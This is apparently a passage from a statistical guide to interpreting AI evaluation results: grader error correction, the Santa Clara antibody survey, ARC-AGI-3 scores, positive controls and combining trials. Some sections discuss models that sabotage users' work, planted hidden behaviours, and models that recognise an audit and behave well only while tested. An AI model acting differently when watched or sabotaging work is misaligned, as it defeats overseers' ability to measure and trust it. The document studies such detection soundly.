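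About 80% of the variance comes from the 200 clean transcripts. Even if the evaluators ran the model an unlimited number of times, the standard error would only fall from 0.88 points to 0.79. The uncertainty in the sensitivity contributes almost nothing, because the formula multiplies it by θ², which is tiny when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling a few examples of each kind first and then using the remaining labels on whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For this grader, that would mean labelling roughly 150 clean transcripts for every harmful one. This split is only safe if the evaluators have good reason to think that the sensitivity is near 0.90.

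Rare harms require far more calibration data than an ordinary benchmark does. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge marks 30% of a model's answers as correct, but it also marks 30% of incorrect answers as correct, so the corrected score is zero. They report that about 200 labelled examples narrow the interval to less than 10 points, although their formula appears to require nearly twice as many. An interval 10 points wide is far too wide to be useful for a harm rate of 0.2%.

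### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in April 2020. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tested 3,330 residents for antibodies to the new coronavirus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. They had two sets of blood samples from before the pandemic to check for false positives. The test's manufacturer had found 2 positives among 371 samples, and Stanford had found none among 30, for a total of 2 false positives in 401.

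The researchers weighted the results to match the county's population by sex, ethnicity and postcode, which raised the figure from 1.5% to 2.8%. After correcting for the test's errors under three sets of assumptions, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That meant 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. It also implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, well below most other estimates at the time.

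Two false positives in 401 is a rate of 0.5%, which predicts about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. But the researchers' 95% interval for the specificity went down to 98.3%, which predicts 57 false positives, more than the 50 positives they found. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told The Stanford Daily that the true infection rate was obviously not zero but that the data were "consistent with zero". The county already had 956 confirmed cases, so the virus was known to be present. The survey was meant to estimate how many more people had been infected, which required separating true positives from false ones.

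Bendavid and colleagues noted that their estimate would fall below 1% if the specificity was under 97.9%, but their intervals barely reflected this risk. For the pooled test data, they reported 2.0% to 3.5%, while the formula above gives about 1.6% to 3.9% for the same inputs. Members of a household also tend to infect one another, and allowing for this would have widened the interval further. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the unweighted counts with a model that treats the specificity, the sensitivity and the infection rate as unknown, and obtained a 95% interval from 0 to 1.8%.

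The Stanford team revised its preprint at the end of April with data from 13 specificity studies, which covered 3,324 samples. The estimated specificity was still 99.5%, but its interval had narrowed to between 99.2% and 99.7%. With specificity in that range, the test would produce between 10 and 27 false positives, which could no longer account for all 50 positive results. The unweighted infection rate was now estimated at 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%.

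Gelman and Carpenter objected to pooling the 13 studies as if they were one large study, because the false-positive rates differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The rate in the Santa Clara survey could therefore also have differed from the average. When they let the error rates vary from study to study, the interval for the infection rate widened to between 0.1% and 2.1%. For that result, they assumed that the rates vary only modestly. With a weaker assumption, the upper end of the interval rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured the test's sensitivity. An earlier reanalysis of the revised data, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), had given 0.3% to 2.4%.

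The peer-reviewed version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), keeps the unweighted interval of 0.7% to 1.8% instead of adopting the wider intervals, and reports a weighted rate of 2.8% (1.3% to 4.2%). Other tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in the same month found lower rates. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) and one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%). Neither group is a random sample of the population, so these results don't settle the question. The revised survey is reasonable evidence that many infections had gone unrecorded, but the claim that there were at least 50 times as many infections as recorded cases depended on a more precise estimate of the test's specificity than the first 401 samples could provide.

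### Weak graders and borrowed calibration

Evaluators who measure a grader's errors on one model's transcripts and use the result to correct another model's scores are making the assumption that Gelman and Carpenter criticised. Lee and colleagues show that this correction is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) examines what happens if the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer.

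The correction for grader error divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags clean and harmful transcripts equally often. The smaller J is, the more an error in the assumed false-positive rate distorts the corrected rate. If the assumed rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate for a rare harm is off by about 1.1 points when J is 0.89 and by about 11 points when J is 0.09.

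Fiedler found values that low on real data. Two AI judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52. In biology, a correction that used one model's calibration for both reversed the sign of the difference between the models, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. These judges were marking exam answers, so their J values are weak evidence about graders that look for harmful behaviour, but the correction divides by J for every grader.

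A good grader can also reverse a ranking when the harm is rare. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of runs and model B in 0.5%. The grader catches 90% of cases from either model, but it wrongly flags 1% of A's clean transcripts and 2% of B's, perhaps because B writes more fiction about crime. The flagged rates are then 1.9% for A and 2.4% for B. If the evaluators correct both rates using the grader's error rates on A, they get 1.0% for A and 1.6% for B, and wrongly conclude that B misbehaves more often.

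Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and publishing the difference between models with its interval. An interval that includes zero does not by itself justify using the same calibration for both models. For Mistral Large on mathematics, the interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero but also a very large difference.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division by J. People label a random sample of the model's own transcripts, and evaluators compute how much the grader's flagged rate exceeds the human rate in that sample. They then subtract this excess from the grader's flagged rate in the full set. If the grader flags 1.2% overall, and flags two more transcripts than people do in a sample of 200, the estimate is 1.2% − 1.0%, or 0.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this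 method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The gain is modest for the grader in our example, whose standard error is about 0.8 points instead of 0.9, but larger for weak graders. A refined version of the method also stayed reliable at low values of J in Fiedler's simulations. However, every new model needs a new set of human labels.

### No flags from a grader that misses most defects

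A grader with low sensitivity is most misleading when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed or failed each test conversation, and people then read the same conversations in full. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the readers found (22%, interval 6% to 55%). Across all batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed every conversation, but the human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

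When the grader flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reader who sees only the zero cannot put any limit on the true rate. This is correct if the sensitivity is unknown. If it is known, the evaluator can divide the usual upper bound by the sensitivity. For 100 conversations without a flag, the bound is 3% with a perfect grader, 15% with a sensitivity of 0.2 (one harmful answer caught in five), and nearly 50% with a sensitivity of 0.06. For 1,000 runs without a flag, a sensitivity of 0.2 raises the bound from 0.3% to 1.5%. In the batch with 23 defects, the check caught none, so its sensitivity there could have been zero, in which case no bound exists.

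The low figure in this study reflects the design of the check more than the ability of the language model behind it. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software ignored these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Nobody measured how many of the 125 notes were right, so a check that used them might have raised many false alarms. The study also covers only one product, and its test conversations contained an unusually large share of the defects that the check was worst at finding. Its sensitivity figures count recurring problems instead of individual conversations, so they are too rough to use in a correction.

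### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to have people read every flagged transcript, as reviewers at the UK's AI Security Institute did when they traced the flags in their sabotage tests to the judge's errors. In our example, reviewers would read 12 transcripts. Suppose they confirm two. If they are right, no false flags remain, so the calculation no longer needs the specificity. The estimate is 2/1,000 divided by the sensitivity of 0.90, or 0.22% as before, but the 95% interval shrinks from 0–1.9% to 0.03–0.8% and now excludes zero. The amount of reading grows with the number of transcripts graded, and a million would produce about 10,000 false flags.

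Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Reviewers who know that the grader flagged every transcript they see may also be too quick to agree with it, so evaluators should mix in unflagged transcripts without identifying them.

Reviewing the flagged transcripts doesn't show how many harmful ones the grader missed. If its sensitivity were 0.2 instead of 0.90, the same two confirmed cases would imply a true rate of 1%. To check for misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and the sample must be large when harm is rare. If they read 100 of the 988 unflagged transcripts and find no harm, up to 3% of the 988, or about 29, could still be harmful. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 transcripts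 without finding harm, which is more transcripts than this evaluation has.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of research papers. At that pace, grading 3,000 transcripts would take about 475 hours. Using a second AI grader would take less human time, but it may miss the same things as the first, since the criticisms of different AI reviewers in that study overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

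A larger calibration set narrows the interval without anyone reading the flags, but it requires many labels. To distinguish a flagged rate of 1.2% from a false-positive rate of 1%, evaluators would need about 9,500 clean transcripts, even with unlimited runs of the model under test. Those transcripts also have to resemble the model's own, because a specificity measured on easy cases will be too high. An evaluator with few flags and a limited budget should therefore have people read the flags first, then use the remaining hours to check unflagged transcripts for cases the grader missed.

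## Checking that the test could have detected the effect

A grader can only flag behaviour that occurs during the test. If the scenarios never give a model a reason to misbehave, or if the tasks are too hard for any model to solve, even a perfect grader will find nothing. The value of a null result therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole test, not just the grader.

### What a clean result is worth

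Suppose evaluators believe there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work in some situations. They audit the model with a test that never raises false alarms, and they find nothing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the behaviour anyway:

probability after a clean result = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / (prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior))

If the audit catches half of the models that have the behaviour, the answer is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If it catches 95% of them, the answer is 0.005/0.905, or 0.55%.

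| Sensitivity of the audit | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the behaviour after a clean result | 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.55% | 0.11% |

A clean result multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the share of cases that the audit misses. Cutting that share from 50% to 5% reduces the remaining risk about tenfold. Evaluators who are unsure of the audit's sensitivity should use its average. If they think sensitivities of 50% and 95% are equally likely, the average is 72.5%, which leaves a 3.0% probability of the behaviour.

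Repeating an audit helps only if a second attempt could find what the first one missed. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of catching any given case of sabotage, five clean audits lower the probability of sabotage from 10% to 0.35%. But if the audit always catches half of the possible kinds of sabotage and never catches the other half, the probability after five clean audits is 5.3%, the same as after one.

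When a test can also raise false alarms, evaluators have to compare how likely a clean result is if the model has the behaviour with how likely it is if the model doesn't. Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes this comparison for red-team campaigns, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. In one of its invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so a prior probability of 10% drops to 1.2%. Another campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, and its failure lowers the same prior only to 6.9%. Red-teamers usually report how often their attacks succeed, which doesn't distinguish these two campaigns.

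The value of a clean result also depends on which harm rates are being compared. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, lowers the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about fourteenfold, but it lowers the odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur points out that at the higher pair of rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This comparison is a little misleading, because a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one would also be evidence for the lower rate.

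Skilled attackers can provide as much evidence with far fewer trials. One failure of the first campaign shifts the odds between unsafe and acceptable as much as about 4,400 clean prompts shift the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But evaluators have to count campaigns, not individual prompts. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the answer to the last, that is one trial. An independent repetition would need a fresh start with a different expert.

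### Tests that are too hard

Capability tests often have low sensitivity because of a floor effect, in which the tasks are so hard that weak and strong models all score near zero. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which presents a set of visual puzzles, gives an example. On an easier predecessor, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% and its smaller o3-mini scored 34.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, both scored 3.0%. The paper generally treats scores below 5% as noise, a threshold based on experience rather than calculation.

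The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the tests, lists the scores of four leading models in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

The scoring rule affects what such a number can mean. For each level that a model completes, it receives

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the model needed)²

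with a cap slightly above human efficiency. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the last for 5/15. The total is the average over 55 private games.

Completing the first level of one game at human efficiency therefore adds 0.12 percentage points to the total, so a score of 0.50% equals about four such levels. But a model that completed the first level of all 55 games using five times as many actions as a person, roughly the most the rules allow, would score only 0.27%. If it completed every level of every game at that pace, it would score 4%. A score near zero could therefore come from a few lucky successes on first levels or from completing many of them inefficiently.

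The ranking of the models was even less informative. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. In the April version of the paper, Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first. Its gain of a quarter of a percentage point corresponds to about two introductory levels.

Within six months, scores had risen above the floor. Most of the figures below come from *ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other two come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, where the commentator Alberto collected them in July. All are for the private games, run in the scaffold that ARC Prize calls its standard harness.

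| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

### What a forecaster could have concluded in March

The March scores did support the claim that no model of the time could work out many of these games and play them efficiently in the standard harness. A model that did so in even one game in ten would have scored about 10%.

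The scores did not show how far the models were from being able to do so. The next two models in the table scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted no progress. Earlier versions of the test gave conflicting precedents. The first ARC-AGI test remained unsolved from 2019 to 2024, while the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to at least 90.4% in July 2026. A reasonable forecast in March would have given substantial probability both to scores staying near zero for several years and to a rapid rise. When Alberto wrote that an extended trend line would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year, GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 7.8%.

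Before the launch, the test's developers expected models to still need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. But in a different harness, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Some of the rise may reflect changes in the test conditions. According to a repost of ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation changed its standard instructions to encourage models to carry information from turn to turn. Because of the cost, it did not retest six earlier models. Developers could also train later models on similar games once the format was public.

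The standard harness also held scores down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a high score and tested only its own model, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. With a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9% on the private games instead of 62.7%.

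ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and that is a good reason to use it for rankings. But a forecaster who wants to know what a model can do in a commercial product needs the result with the product's own settings. Comparing a score from one condition with a score from the other is worse than using either condition alone. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first was measured with OpenAI's memory features and the second with the standard harness.

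The 99.9% score shows the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's memory features, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so close to the maximum that the test could barely show whether more reasoning helps.

### Finer measurement

Part of a floor effect can come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each step. On 100 such tasks with one attempt each, evaluators would see the following:

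| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of any success in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 80% | 10.7% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 34.9% | Over 99% |

The model's success rate per step rises by ten points from each row to the next, but its score barely changes at first and then jumps by 24 points. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this kind of scoring made many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. That same year, Hu and colleagues proposed measuring very low success rates by repeating attempts until the model succeeds.

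Suppose one model succeeds in one out of 200 attempts on every task, and a weaker one in one out of 2,000. With a single attempt at each of 100 tasks, the first model scores zero 61% of the time and the second 95% of the time, so the test usually won't separate them. With 100 attempts per task, evaluators can expect about 50 successes from the first and 5 from the second. But one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost about $26,000, so 100 runs would cost about $2.6 million. Evaluators can reduce the cost by repeating only a random sample of the tasks.

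If evaluators can see a model's word probabilities, they can also record the probability it assigns to the correct answer. On a multiple-choice question, they would notice a rise from 2% to 30% even if the model still preferred a wrong answer at 40%. The rise doesn't guarantee later success, because the correct answer may be taking probability from the other wrong answers and may never overtake the leading one.

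Partial credit is a third way to detect progress near the floor, as scoring separate steps did in the trial with novices. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for each level, but it squares the efficiency, which removes most of the credit for inefficient solutions. A model that completed every level with five times as many actions as a human would score 4%, compared with 20% without squaring. The ARC Prize Foundation chose squaring to distinguish near-human performance from much less efficient play. This makes the score more informative near the top of the scale and less informative near the bottom.

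Reading a model's attempts can reveal what its score doesn't show. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. AI tools read them first, and people checked the findings. In one game, Opus noticed by its fourth step that a certain action rotated a container, but never worked out what the rotation was for and scored 0%. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory of how a game worked, while GPT-5.5 often described the right idea without acting on it. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.5's explanations came from special runs that asked it to say more about its thinking.

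The recordings also show that partial credit can make forecasters too optimistic if they treat it as evidence of understanding. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did. By chance, the mistake did no harm until the next level, and Opus never recovered from it.

Not every jump comes from the scoring rule. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. If understanding comes all at once, a more lenient scoring rule would have given little warning of the rise. Someone who needs the whole task done also has good reason to measure complete success, since a model with a 70% chance of completing each step will finish fewer than 3% of ten-step tasks. Evaluators can publish the rate of complete success for that reader and a finer-grained score for forecasting.

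### Planting a known effect

Evaluators can measure a test's sensitivity with a positive control. In a safety audit, one team trains a model to have a specific behaviour, such as secretly favouring one company's products, and a second team audits the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The share of these models in which the auditors find the behaviour is an estimate of the audit's sensitivity. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the planted behaviour.

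A handful of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If auditors find the behaviour in nine of ten models where it was planted, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 55% to 99.7%. If the prior probability that a model has the behaviour is 10%, a later clean result would lower it to 1.1% at 90% sensitivity, but only to 4.7% at 55%. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of planted cases, the auditors would have to find all of 59 planted cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. They should also audit some models without a planted behaviour, since a team that reported the behaviour in every model would have 100% sensitivity without being able to tell which models had it.

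Capability tests can also have positive controls. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the developers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This shows that people can solve the games, but not that a model can play them through the text interface. Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1% with a Duke University harness containing human-written strategies, so the model could evidently read the screen and send its moves through the interface.

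The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that neither perception nor the format was limiting the models' scores. The experiment supports this for the game in which Opus succeeded. In a second game, Opus scored 0.0% with and without the Duke harness, so the control doesn't explain why it failed there. A positive control checks only the parts of a test that the planted effect depends on, so this one could not rule out every fault in the set-up, as OpenAI's later result with the two memory settings showed.

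Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Developers usually train a planted behaviour with many examples, which may make it more frequent or more uniform than a fault that arises by accident. If auditors find 95% of planted behaviours but only 47.5% of natural ones, the probability that a natural fault is present after a clean result is 5.5%, not 0.55%. Evaluators should therefore treat the measured sensitivity as optimistic unless they have evidence that the planted cases are as hard to find as the real ones.

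Auditors can narrow the gap between planted and natural behaviours by planting several kinds at different strengths, including some that appear only rarely, and reporting the results for each. They can also run the audit on older models whose faults people discovered in ordinary use. Those faults arose naturally, but they may have been discovered because they were easy to notice. A failed control is easier to interpret than a successful one, because if auditors miss most of the planted behaviours, their failure to find a natural one is almost no evidence that it is absent.

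### When a model recognises the test

A positive control can also overstate sensitivity if the model recognises the evaluation and behaves better because of it. Suppose an audit finds 95% of planted behaviours, but a model with the natural behaviour has a 60% chance of recognising the audit and behaving well throughout. The sensitivity is then 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. If the prior probability that the model has the behaviour was 10%, a clean result lowers it to 6.4% rather than 0.55%. Even unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.2%, because a model that recognises the audit would behave well in every run. Kaur similarly argues that different tests provide less independent evidence than they seem to if one response to being tested determines all their results.

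Test recognition also complicates comparisons before and after safety training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the test runs it mistakes for real use and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the runs as tests before training and 80% afterwards, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 2%, although it still misbehaves in 10% of the runs it mistakes for real use.

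Evaluators can check for this by measuring how often the model recognises the test and comparing the misbehaviour rate in runs with and without signs of recognition. In the example, the rate in runs where the model didn't recognise the test would be 10% both before and after training. Real data are harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and scenarios that are easy to recognise may differ in other ways. Evaluators could get stronger evidence by making the scenarios more realistic and seeing whether the rate changes, or by comparing the scenarios with records of actual use.

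In capability tests, familiarity can push scores up instead. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles from an earlier version of ARC-AGI, the model's reasoning used the test's usual numbering of colours, which the instructions had not mentioned. The foundation took this as strong evidence that its puzzles, or close copies, were well represented in the training data. For ARC-AGI-3, it made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

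## Updating beliefs on a series of measurements

When one test can't distinguish a small effect from no effect, researchers usually run another, often a more precise one. Suppose three successive trials measure how much access to an AI system raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task. The first finds an increase of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 4, the second finds 4 with a standard error of 3, and the third finds 1.5 with a standard error of 1.5. Concluding that the effect is real because all three estimates are positive would read too much into these numbers, and so would concluding that it is an illusion because the estimates shrink as the trials become more precise.

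### Weighting estimates by their precision

If the three trials measure the same quantity and their errors are independent, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each estimate by one over its squared standard error:

combined estimate = sum of (estimate / SE²) / sum of (1 / SE²)

standard error of the combined estimate = 1 / √(sum of (1 / SE²))

Halving a standard error takes about four times as many participants, so these weights are roughly proportional to the size of each trial. For the three trials, they give:

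| Trial | Estimate (standard error) | Share of the weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 (4) | 10% | 0.2 to 15.8 |
| Second | 4 (3) | 18% | −1.9 to 9.9 |
| Third | 1.5 (1.5) | 72% | −1.4 to 4.4 |
| Combined | 2.6 (1.3) | 100% | 0.1 to 5.1 |

A plain average would be 4.5 with a standard error of 1.7, because it gives the noisiest trial the same weight as the most precise one.

Before trusting the combined figure, the analyst should check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The heterogeneity statistic Q measures this:

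Q = sum of ((estimate − combined estimate) / SE)²

If all the trials measure the same quantity, Q averages the number of trials minus one, called its degrees of freedom. Here the three terms are 1.8, 0.2 and 0.5, so Q is 2.6 on 2 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a Q at least this large 28% of the time, so the decline from 8 to 1.5 is itself within the noise.

A related index, I², estimates the share of the variation between trials that goes beyond chance. It equals 1 − df/Q, where df is the degrees of freedom, and is 22% for this series. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) reports an average I² of about 40% in a large collection of medical analyses.

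With only three trials, however, Q is a weak test. It has to exceed 6.0 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the true effects had been exactly 8, 4 and 1.5, perhaps because each trial recruited more skilled novices than the last, Q would have exceeded 6.0 only a little over a quarter of the time.

The combined interval just excludes zero, but it includes zero after any of three reasonable changes to the analysis. One is to drop the first trial, on the ground that its researchers reported it because the result was large. The other two trials give a combined estimate of 2.0, with a standard error of 1.3 and an interval from −0.6 to 4.6.

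The second change is to allow for a systematic error that all three trials share. Perhaps the same examiners judged success in every trial and were slightly too generous to participants who described their work fluently, as people with an AI system might. If the standard error of this bias is 1 point, the analyst adds it after combining the trials, because averaging doesn't reduce it. The total standard error is √(1.27² + 1²), or 1.6, and the interval runs from −0.6 to 5.8. Adding more trials with the same examiners would never bring the standard error below 1. The analyst can't use Q to detect the bias, because it moves all three estimates by the same amount.

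The third is to let the true effect vary between trials. The usual method estimates this variation from how far Q exceeds its degrees of freedom, and adds it to each trial's squared standard error. The combined estimate is then 3.1, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.3. It rises because the weights are now more equal, so the first trial counts for 15% instead of 10%. Giving the first trial more weight is a mistake if its estimate is inflated.

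Whether the series shows any effect therefore depends on choices we can't settle from the data. The upper end of the interval depends less on them, staying between 4.6 and 6.3 points throughout. A true effect of 8 points, the best guess after the first trial, is now hard to defend.

### Why first findings shrink

Researchers are more likely to publish a first result, and readers are more likely to hear about it, if it is statistically significant. With a standard error of 4, an estimate has to be at least 7.8 points from zero to be significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it.

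Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this inflation with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. It depends on the power of the study. At 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12, so a significant result is nearly the right size on average. It becomes a problem below 50% power and grows quickly as power falls further. A trial like the first one would give these results:

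| True effect, in points | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9.4 | – |
| 2 | 8% | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 17% | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 52% | 11.1 | 1.4 |

The average size of a significant estimate barely depends on the true effect. If researchers report a later trial whatever it finds, its estimate will average the true effect of 0, 2, 4 or 8 points, so it will usually be smaller than the first in all four cases. So neither the decline nor the fact that some effect remains is evidence about whether the effect is real. The first estimate of 8 points is smaller than the average significant result in every row, including the row with no effect. If the researchers would have published only a significant result, their finding is very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

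Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which attractive parents seemed to have more daughters. Among first-born children, 56% were girls for the most attractive parents, compared with 48% for the rest. This 8-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But known influences on the sex ratio usually change it by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would be about 8 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, the estimate would be 25 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

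This calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, and critics can always dispute the analyst's choice. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman writes that he would not typically use the method because he prefers not to summarise results by their statistical significance. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Lakens finds this surprising because the original article recommends making such calculations both before and after collecting data. The table's arithmetic isn't in dispute, but it applies only to results selected for being significant. If the first trial had a registered plan and its researchers had committed to publishing any outcome, its estimate is unbiased and belongs in the average.

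To help tell whether an effect is real, an analyst can divide each estimate by its standard error. If the effect is real and constant, this ratio should grow as the trials become more precise. In this series it falls from 2.0 to 1.3 to 1.0. A true effect of 2.6 points would give ratios of about 0.7, 0.9 and 1.7 on average, but each ratio varies by about 1 in either direction by chance, so the fall is only weak evidence against an effect. A fourth trial with a standard error of 0.5 would nearly settle whether the effect exists, because an effect of 2.6 points would then be about five standard errors from zero. That trial would need about nine times as many participants as the third.

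### When an upper bound keeps falling

Many series consist of upper bounds instead of estimates. For example, a first test might find no effect and rule out any larger than 10, and more precise tests might then rule out effects larger than 1 and then 0.1. The bound falls because the tests improve, and it would fall the same way whether the true effect were 0.05 or zero. A real effect stops the decline only when the tests become precise enough to detect it.

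Failing to find an effect still makes it less likely that one exists, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much less likely. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that the effect is exactly zero and a 50% probability that it is real, with its size spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. Each of the four tenfold ranges (0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100) then has a probability of 12.5%.

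Ruling out everything above 1 removes two of the four ranges. That leaves 50% for zero and 25% for a real effect, so the probability of zero rises to 50/75, or 67%. Ruling out everything above 0.1 leaves 12.5% for a real effect and raises the probability of zero to 50/62.5, or 80%. Lowering the upper limit a thousandfold, from 100 to 0.1, therefore changes the odds in favor of zero from even to four to one.

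Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

| Belief before the tests | Probability of zero if nothing above 1 | If nothing above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds; size even in logarithm, 0.01 to 100 | 67% | 80% |
| Even odds; size even in logarithm, 0.0001 to 100 | 60% | 67% |
| Even odds; all sizes from 0 to 100 equally likely | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% zero; size even in logarithm, 0.01 to 100 | 18% | 31% |
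| Even odds; size even in logarithm, 0.01 to 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the analyst expected a large effect because 99% of the sizes from 0 to 100 are above 1, so not finding one is strong evidence against that belief. In the last row, a theory predicted an effect too small for any of the tests to detect, so their failure to find it is not evidence for or against the theory. Two people who start from different rows can both reason correctly and still disagree after seeing the same bounds. They can make progress by stating in advance what size they expect, because a test can then count against their predictions.

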